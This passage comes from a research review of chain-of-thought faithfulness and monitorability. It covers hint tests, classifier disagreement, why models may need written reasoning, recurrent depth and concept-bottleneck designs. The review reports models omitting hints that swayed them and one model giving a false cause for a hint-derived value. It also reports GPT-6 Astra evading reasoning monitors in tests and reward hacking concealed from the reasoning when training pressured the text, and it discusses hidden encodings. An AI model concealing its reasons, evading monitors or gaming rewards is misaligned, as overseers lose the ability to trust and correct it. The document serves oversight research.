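Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted version of the model may have changed, and that the two judges applied different criteria. Any of these could account for much of the gap, so the higher figure isn't evidence that models now acknowledge hints more often.

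The test also assumes that the hint caused the switch. A model that is nearly split between two options may switch for an unrelated reason, and then there is no influence from the hint to report. This matters most for hints that seldom work. The claim about the model's earlier answer produced only 650 switches, some of which may have been coincidences, and had the lowest acknowledgement rate, at 35.5 per cent.

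#### The thinking text and the reply

Reasoning models write a long thinking text and then a separate reply to the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by the hint.

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and reply | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
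| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the replies would therefore have had no sign of the hint in two-thirds of these cases. Step-3.5-Flash had hint words in the thinking text alone in 94.7 per cent of its cases, the highest share of the 12 models. The share for GPT-OSS-120B was 93 per cent, and none of its 819 replies contained a hint word. The share was lowest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 19.6 per cent.

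The search words included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning unrelated to the hint. The true share of thinking texts that acknowledge the hint is therefore probably lower than the measured share. A reply without hint words is not necessarily an attempt to conceal the hint, because a reply to a multiple-choice question may contain little more than a letter. Still, anyone checking for such influences needs access to the thinking text.

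### Three rates from the same answers

The measured rate at which chains of thought acknowledge a hint can depend on the method used to judge them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases. The second accepted every case that matched a pattern and sent the rest to a panel of three language models, which brought the rate to 82.6 per cent. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer or was only mentioned, and it found acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent.

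| Hint | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For the professor's opinion, the panel method and Sonnet gave the same verdict in 56.5 per cent of cases. That is barely more than coincidence would produce. Two judges who said yes at random in 97.3 and 53.9 per cent of cases would agree 53.7 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

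κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Nearly all the disagreements went the same way. In 883 cases, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet didn't, and in only 2 cases was it the reverse.

A text can mention the professor and then give an independent argument for C. The word patterns count this as an acknowledgement, while Sonnet may classify the argument as not relying on the professor. Young declines to call either classifier correct, and they seem to measure different things. The more lenient word patterns are better for warning a reader that a hint was present. Checking whether the text gives the real reason for the answer requires something like Sonnet's stricter classification, though even that is based only on the text.

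The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by the panel method, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh by Sonnet's, with 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young recommends that researchers report the range across several classifiers. Rates from two papers can be safely compared only if both used the same classifier.

### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

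Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to measuring faithfulness with hints. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, so any short account of it has to leave things out. They argue that reasoning which omits the hint may be incomplete without describing the rest falsely.

In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains left out the hint that had changed the answer. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of these chains passed the filler test, meaning the answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be given Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test passed it.

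These results show that the reasoning, or the knowledge in it, influenced the answer. They don't contradict the hint test, which checks whether the text mentions a particular cause. The chemical argument that doesn't mention the professor would correctly pass the filler test and correctly fail the hint test.

#### Influence that passes through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence distinguishes two ways a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The model wrote the "old" reasoning without the hint, and the "new" reasoning after seeing the hint but without mentioning it.

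direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose that p, the probability of the hinted answer, is 0.10 with no hint and the old reasoning. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises p to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Swapping in the new reasoning without the hint raises p to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The new reasoning therefore pushes the model towards the hinted answer even without the hint, so it can't be merely a rationalisation of a decision already made.

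When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. Results for larger models were mixed. For Qwen3-32B, hints in the metadata had a negative indirect effect, meaning the reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Where the indirect effect is positive, Zaman and Srivastava are right that the text is part of how the model reached its answer. But a reader of that text would still not know that the professor's opinion led the model to make this argument rather than another.

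#### More attempts, more mentions

If models omit a hint because they compress their reasoning, they should sometimes mention it when given more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 reasoning chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 chains. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models, and extra attempts made little difference for two less conversational kinds of hint.

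This is weak support, because people usually read one chain, not sixteen. If each chain had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. We would therefore expect the same curve from a model that leaves out the hint 87 per cent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But random mentions would also produce a nearly flat curve for a hint that the model almost never mentions.

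They also suggest that tight length limits cause many of the omissions. But Chen and colleagues found that chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

#### What the omission costs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also argued in 2025 that thinking text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. A company that monitors a model for misconduct needs the text to contain enough to raise suspicion, but doesn't need a complete list of causes. Young thinks his results support METR's position, since about 88 per cent of the thinking texts contained hint words. However, his hints were unusually conspicuous, and a monitor would have found nothing in the other 12 per cent.

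Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is a dangerous risk. That standard would rule out every explanation method in use. A better reply is that some chains of thought give a false cause rather than just omitting the real one. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of its activations showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hint. The text presents 0.8 as a result of the calculation, so it misdescribes how the model got the number.

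A hint test alone can't distinguish these cases, because in both the answer changes and the text leaves out the reason. Lindsey and colleagues needed access to the model's internals to find out which case they had.

### Testing the tests on edited models

The tests disagree, and normally nobody can tell which to believe because nobody knows the right explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created cases where the right explanation is known. They edited one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore right for the first copy and wrong for the second.

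A good faithfulness test should score the right explanation higher than the wrong one. For each pair of explanations, Zaman and Srivastava give a test 1 point if it does this, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise, then average the points over all pairs. A test that scored explanations at random would average 0.5.

They used four tasks. One tested simple facts. Another used analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to France", which a model can complete because Paris is the capital of France or merely because it is a city in France. In the counting task, a model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An edit that turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture leaves the answer at two but changes the reason. The last task was a set of 200 questions that take several steps to answer. The table gives the scores for Qwen-2.5-7B first, then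 those for Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, compares which input words mattered for the answer with which mattered for the explanation.

| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Cutting short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Inserted error | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
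| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

The filler test did best overall and was the only one that beat guessing on every task with both models. On multi-step questions, which are closest to how chains of thought are really used, no other test reliably beat guessing.

These scores come from graded versions of the tests, which measure how far the model's score for its answer falls. The original yes-or-no versions record only whether the answer changes. With Qwen, most yes-or-no versions did worse than the graded ones, although the yes-or-no paraphrase test did better on three of the four tasks. The filler test dropped the most, to between 0.44 and 0.50. Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no filler test to defend chains that omit a hint, so their own benchmark weakens that part of the defence.

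The filler test's success also has a simpler interpretation. If the same three dots replace both explanations, the model's score after the replacement is the same for both, so the test favours whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. In the edited models, that tends to be the explanation that agrees with the edit. But a persuasive, irrelevant argument could also raise confidence in ordinary use.

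The benchmark depends on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model found the right explanation more probable than the wrong one. The models nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the capitals of countries are so well known. We therefore can't learn much from the analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's 0.94. In most of the experiments, the researchers made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations to match instead of taking them from the models. The benchmark also can't evaluate hint tests, which produced the best-known rates, because these tests require the model to write a new explanation for each altered prompt.

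In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on reasoning chains already labelled faithful or unfaithful. They measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. On five datasets with Qwen3, a detector that cut the reasoning short averaged 0.61, and a language model that judged the text averaged 0.58. Their own detector, VERITAS, averaged 0.75. It translates the activations at each layer and stage of the reasoning into the words they make the model likely to produce, and learns which patterns go with faithful chains.

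VERITAS learned from labelled examples, which gave it an advantage over the method of cutting the reasoning short, and any systematic mistakes in the labels would also favour it. It needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't run it on most commercial models. They have to rely on those models' text and answers, which gave weaker results.

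## What makes a model depend on the reasoning it writes

Some problems may be too long for a model to solve without writing down its reasoning, so it would fail if it couldn't write. Theorists have proved versions of this claim, which gives some hope that written reasoning will stay informative as models improve. But the proofs don't require the writing to be readable, and newer models can do much more before writing anything.

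### Five cups

Suppose five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E, and someone swaps the contents of two cups at a time. To work out which cup holds ball A at the end, a person with a pencil would write down the arrangement after each swap.

| Cups swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

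Ball A ends up in cup 5. Each line depends only on the line above and one swap, so a thousand swaps would take longer but be no harder.

A transformer that must name the cup immediately has only one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer does a limited amount of work on the output of the layer below. A longer list of swaps gives the model more positions to process, but it processes them in parallel, so it does more total work without being able to do more sequential steps. If a puzzle needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model can't solve it reliably in one pass.

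A transformer can carry out more steps in sequence than it has layers if it writes out intermediate results. A result computed at one layer is available only to higher layers, at the same position or a later one. It can reach the first layer again only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of the input. With 100 layers and 500 written tokens, a computation can pass through up to 50,000 layers in sequence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues trace these routes on a diagram of the transformer and conclude that long serial reasoning has to pass through the written text.

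William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the argument precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which are solvable by circuits of a fixed depth. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any machine that reads its input item by item and is always in one of a fixed set of states. In the cups puzzle, tracking ball A takes five states, one for each cup, and tracking the whole arrangement takes 120. If the number of steps can grow as any power of the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input's length.

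Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested the idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). One task, a general form of the cups puzzle, was to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. Writing out steps made small transformers much more accurate, particularly those with few layers.

### How long is long enough?

Nobody has proved that the cups puzzle lies outside TC0, but a theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 implies that it does, unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same. A more serious limitation is that the theory is about puzzles of unlimited length, while real questions are finite.

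For a puzzle of moderate length, a model could combine swaps in pairs instead of following them one by one. The first two swaps in the table together move the contents of cup 1 to cup 3, cup 2 to cup 1 and cup 3 to cup 2. The last two exchange cups 3 and 5, and cups 1 and 4. The model can work out both combined moves at the same time and then join them, which takes two rounds instead of four steps. Each round halves the number of moves, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. A model with 100 layers probably has enough depth for that, if it learned the method in training, so the theory doesn't show that it must write out any steps to solve a puzzle with a thousand swaps.

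Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. One example is repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by some large number, where each squaring needs the previous result. A model with a fixed number of layers should run out of layers much sooner on such problems. But nobody knows how to tell which kind of problem a medical diagnosis or a legal question is.

An experiment by Basu and Chakraborty gives some reason to doubt that the necessity argument applies to everyday problems. They built four artificial tasks with 100 examples each and, as in their main study, removed one sentence at a time from the models' reasoning. If the argument held, the models should have depended most on their written reasoning in sequential arithmetic. But on that task, removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer only 7 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2's 18 per cent. On film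 reviews with conflicting evidence, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", the figures were 35 and 28 per cent. The sums were probably short enough for these models to do internally, although later sentences may also have repeated the removed results. For MiniMax-M2.5, removing almost any step changed the answer on both tasks.

### Writing that a person can't follow

A model that must write to solve a problem doesn't have to write steps a person would recognise. It could use a different arbitrary word for each of the 120 arrangements, such as "lamp" for B A C D E and "river" for B C A D E. A chain beginning "lamp river" would then hold the same information as the table. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 can carry up to about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,257), more than the roughly 6.9 bits (log₂ 120) needed to identify an arrangement of the balls.

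A model could also do the swaps internally and write down only every tenth arrangement. Each entry would be correct, and the model would depend on it, but a reader would have to guess the swaps in between.

The argument also gives no reason to expect the text to mention every influence. Given a note that a professor favours answer C, the model can give C more weight in a single pass, because this takes hardly any sequential work. The note can therefore influence the answer without any written steps, even if the chemistry in the question needs many.

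Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to reason in text and merely tending to. A model asked for the capital of France may write two sentences first because it has learned to write that way, although it could have answered immediately. Its reasoning may be informative, but only because of a habit that further training can change. Even on hard problems, writing in readable English is partly a habit.

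Their case for monitoring relies on the harder problems, because they argue that the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, will probably require planning that a model can't do without writing it down. That was reasonable in 2025, but it depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing, which has grown quickly.

### What models solve without writing

Researchers can measure what a model can do without written reasoning by requiring an immediate answer and noting how long the same tasks take people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics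 alone. The researchers who made the first estimate had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. It clearly improved on tasks that need serial reasoning, including chains of look-ups in which each result determines the next. These tasks closely resemble the cups puzzle. However, the time a person takes on a task is only a rough guide to how many sequential steps a model needs, because a person may spend several minutes on recall or arithmetic that a model does in a few layers.

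OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines what drives such changes. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well someone can detect particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm, from its written reasoning. The researchers used two proxies for it, which were how capable a model is without written reasoning and how far it can control what that reasoning says. Models differ in this control, which OpenAI had also studied earlier in the year.

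Researchers found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text generated by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

#### Better prediction means more silent work

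The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(i) ), summed over all n tokens

Here p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that it has since fallen below 0.8 for OpenAI's models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45.

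Pretraining should reduce a model's dependence on written reasoning, because much text gives a result without the working. To predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to do in one pass the calculation that the writer may have done on paper, and pretraining rewards it for succeeding. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. A correlation across successive models can't isolate the cause, because developers also change many other things between models.

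Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, agrees that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without showing it in their text, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. But he objects to using perplexity as a general measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, yet the three score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capability. Most of that improvement must have come after pretraining, and because o1 and o3 are reasoning models, much of it probably depends on the text they write. Perplexity could therefore be a good guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, even if it misses a large part of what the model can do overall.

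#### Two imperfect proxies

OpenAI warns that neither proxy is the same as monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning and use it. A model may also be able to control its reasoning without using that ability to mislead anyone. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the study, reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

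Developers could spend more on computation to get readable reasoning. The same article describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model writing at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

### Running the layers again before writing

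Recurrent depth is a change of architecture that directly weakens the necessity argument. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth sends the output of a later layer back to an earlier one and runs those layers again before it writes anything. If all the layers repeat, then

sequential layers per written token = number of layers × number of passes

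so 100 layers run twice give a sequence of 200. Understanding AI, a publication about the technology, explains the attraction: such a model may reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers but need less memory.

The model keeps its full activation vectors between passes. It doesn't have to reduce intermediate results to tokens, so it produces no intermediate text for a person to read. If the number of passes is fixed, the theorems still apply with a larger number of layers, and some problems still require too many steps for the model to solve without writing them out. If the number of passes could grow with the difficulty of the problem, the model would no longer need to write out its reasoning.

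Understanding AI reports that OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra, but the company's own accounts of why Astra is harder to monitor don't settle how much this matters. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why models have become harder to monitor, and recurrent depth isn't among them: models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter without reasoning.

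In a public post quoted by Understanding AI, Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn this into a number of layers. His statement suggests that any looping in Astra is modest, but later models could loop more. Sify reports that Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, warns against assuming that looping explains why Astra is harder to monitor. The November study supports a general link between some architectural changes and silent reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's ability comes from looping and how much from better pretraining.

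#### OpenAI's account of Astra's reasoning

The decline is better documented than its cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. Most of the evidence comes from such tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

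OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in a code within ordinary-looking text, and infers that the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is the necessity argument again, and it depends on how well the tests detect hidden codes. Tasks that need little reasoning may also now include work that takes a person half an hour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version of the model evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

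### What happens when only the answer earns a reward

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, for example in mathematics, where a program can check them. A model gets the same reward whether it reached the answer through its written steps or another way. Han and colleagues (2026), whom Basu and Chakraborty cite, found that this training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

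Basu and Chakraborty's own results seem to suggest the opposite. The models they class as trained by reinforcement learning to reason, o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, depended on their steps far more than most of the others. They conclude that this kind of training causes the difference. However, they compared different companies' models, not one model before and after training. Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed its training method, so they put it in the group without such training because of how it behaved in their tests, which means its results can't count as evidence for their conclusion. The two DeepSeek-R1 versions, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, are also a problem, because DeepSeek made them by training other models to imitate R1's written solutions and didn't apply reinforcement learning to them directly.

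*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also argues that rewarding verifiable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, without anyone intending it. Both effects could be real. The reward should favour using the text well on problems that a model can't yet solve without writing out its reasoning, but not on easier ones. If so, the same training could make reasoning less faithful as the model improves, because more problems become easy for it.

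Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text can do more damage. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a test from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its products, in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, where a model scores well by a route its developers didn't intend, rose by 26 per cent in the model's solutions over the run, while related words in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the text probably caused the change.

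OpenAI does not supervise the chain of thought, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there, as Pachocki explains. This policy is harder to follow when the reasoning is interleaved with messages to users and other AI systems, because developers have to supervise those messages.

### Training reasoning that matters

Asking a model for better reasoning doesn't seem to make it depend much more on what it writes. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps per film review instead of 12.3. Removing a step changed the answer for 15.4 per cent of the steps, compared with 14.1 per cent with the usual prompt.

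Several groups have therefore tried to reward the connection between the reasoning and the answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a chain of thought C and an output Y is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the reasoning. Suppose a model answers A half the time and C the other half, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its reasoning always makes clear which answer is coming, the mutual information is one bit. If it writes the same general remarks in either case, the mutual information is zero. Nobody has to label good reasoning or train the model against a monitor, so the method avoids the most obvious incentive to hide things.

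Bakker and Anwar tested this training method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The cause was training to write more briefly in one model, training against a monitor in another, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents in the third. The method made the reasoning of all three easier to monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

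However, this reward can make the text agree with the answer while leaving out what swayed the model towards it. A chemical argument for C that never mentions the professor would earn the full reward, because a reader could tell exactly which answer was coming. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026) address this more directly with a method that rewards reasoning if it helps a second model predict what the first would do when the question changes. Mentioning the professor should earn a reward if the training includes changes like removing the note, because a reader who knew about the professor could predict what would happen without it.

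Basu and Chakraborty instead reward steps whose removal affects the answer. Their method, LC-CoSR, finished with an average reward of −0.13, against −0.34 for two rival methods. This reward measures only how well the training met its own objective, so it is weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful. They also found that the models that depended most on their written steps were more easily swayed by a user's opinion. This may be because a model that follows its own text closely also follows misleading text from someone else.

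Bakker and Anwar found that agreement between reasoning and output improved in every setting they tried, but there are two reasons to doubt that such gains will carry over to new tasks. First, in Sun's experiments, training on one measure of faithfulness didn't consistently improve others. Second, how much a model depends on its text varies greatly between tasks, even without special training. For o4-mini, 74 to 88 per cent of steps were necessary on five of Basu and Chakraborty's tasks, but only 24 per cent were necessary on the medical questions, all of which it answered correctly.

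## Models built to predict through stated words or concepts

Training can encourage a model to use the reasoning it writes, but the model may still reach its answer another way. A stricter approach is to design the model so that its prediction can depend only on the stated words or concepts. For example, a classifier that receives only five words of a film review can't rely on the rest of the review.

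In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models whose workings they can read directly. She pointed out that an explanation from a separate method must differ from the model somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the model. Leonelli, in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), shares her distrust of post-hoc methods but objects that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Rudin herself accepts, in the position paper she wrote with Moshkovitz and colleagues, that no directly readable version of a language model is known. Designers have therefore mostly tried to make one stage of the computation readable and left the rest as it was.

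Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such designs need the same tests as any post-hoc method, even when they are called "inherently interpretable." Researchers had also described attention weights this way before experiments cast doubt on the claim.

In addition to agreement and validity, Madsen and colleagues require that the variables named in such a model's explanation take part in computing the output, have accurate descriptions and cover a stated share of the prediction. Engineers can design a model so that the variables take part, but describing them accurately has turned out to be much harder.

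### Selecting words, then predicting

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola built a model in two parts in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). A selector reads the whole text and marks each word as in or out. A predictor then receives only the words marked "in" and gives the answer. Lei and colleagues trained both parts together to keep this total low:

(prediction − correct answer)² + λ₁ · (number of words selected) + λ₂ · (number of times the selection starts or stops)

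The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training favours short selections and unbroken phrases.

The two parts are hard to train together because the selector must either keep or drop each word, so it can't improve by tiny adjustments. Sarthak Jain, Sarah Wiegreffe, Yuval Pinter and Byron Wallace avoided this problem in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They trained an ordinary classifier on full texts, kept the words that a highlighting method scored highest, and trained a second classifier on those words alone. It doesn't matter much if the highlighting misrepresents the first classifier, because the second one gives the answer and receives only the selected words.

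The predictor in either design depends on the selected words and has been trained on fragments. But the selector processes the whole text, so its choice of words can itself signal the answer. Suppose it keeps a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The predictor can learn that a comma indicates a favourable review, and it will then be right as often as the selector is. The comma determines the output, but it doesn't explain why the review counted as favourable.

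The problem would be harder to notice in a more ordinary case, such as a review that mentions "terrible acting but beautiful story". The selector processes the whole sentence, classifies it as favourable and passes only "beautiful" to the predictor, which then gives a favourable answer. A reader would conclude that the model relied on "beautiful", which is true of the predictor. However, the selector had already weighed the story against the acting, and nobody has explained how it did so. A sufficiency test can't reveal this, because it keeps only the selected words, and those are all the predictor ever received.

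Training the parts together rewards codes of this kind whenever they improve the predictions. Training them separately removes that reward, but a classifier that had the full text still makes the selections, and the new classifier will learn any pattern in them. Both designs therefore show accurately what the predictor received, but not why it received it.

### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues used named concepts instead of words in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model turns the input into a list of concept values, and another computes the answer from that list:

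input → concepts → answer

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape, and the answer would be the species. Developers need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. If the last stage is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of the concept values, which anyone can check. A person who notices a wrong concept value can correct it and see how the answer changes.

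The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't mention. Ordinary training can easily produce the "sports" variable that also encodes gender, for example. Suppose the model gives "sports" a value of 0.99 in articles about men's football and 0.95 in articles about women's football. Anyone reading the list would take both values to mean that the article is about sport. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −log(value), which is 0.010 for the men's articles and 0.051 for the women's. Encoding gender therefore raises this penalty by only about 0.04 on the women's articles, and it lets the last stage predict "he" and "she" more accurately.

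Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove this particular code, but a model with many concepts could still switch an irrelevant one on or off as a signal. Koh and colleagues also tried training the last stage on the correct concept labels instead of the model's own estimates. The last stage then doesn't learn to use differences such as 0.99 versus 0.95, but it also isn't trained to handle errors in the estimates.

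Leonelli proposes a stricter bottleneck for public offices. A language model would read an application for benefits and fill in predefined variables, such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of how variables affect one another's probabilities, would then compute the result. Experts would have fixed the diagram before the case arose, and an applicant could challenge a particular entry or link in the diagram. The proposal is attractive where the rules are already known, but Leonelli presents no working system and calls the translation from language into variables the most uncertain part. If an applicant's name influenced how the model filled in an ambiguous employment history, the record would show the resulting employment status but not the name's influence.

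### Steerling-8B

General text needs far more concepts than a benefits form. Steerling-8B is the largest attempt so far to build a language model around named concepts. Guide Labs announced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that February and described it in full in August.

#### Making and labelling the concepts

Madsen and colleagues first had to create the concepts. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model write descriptive tags for each one. They grouped similar tags and removed duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts, including broad subjects, narrow technical ideas and tones of voice. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to text and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

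The labels are rough. When a language model judged how relevant the assigned concepts were to passages outside the labelling model's training data, the average was 2.94 out of 5, though people who rated smaller samples tended to be more generous. A label also says only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage. Steerling-8B therefore learns from the probability that the concept is active at one or more of the masked tokens:

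P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π (1 − k(t)), multiplied over the masked tokens t

If a concept has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 at three tokens, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.86. One high activation is enough to make this probability high, and most of the training doesn't specify which token should have it. The activations are therefore a weak basis for explaining a single token such as "barking".

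#### Splitting a logit

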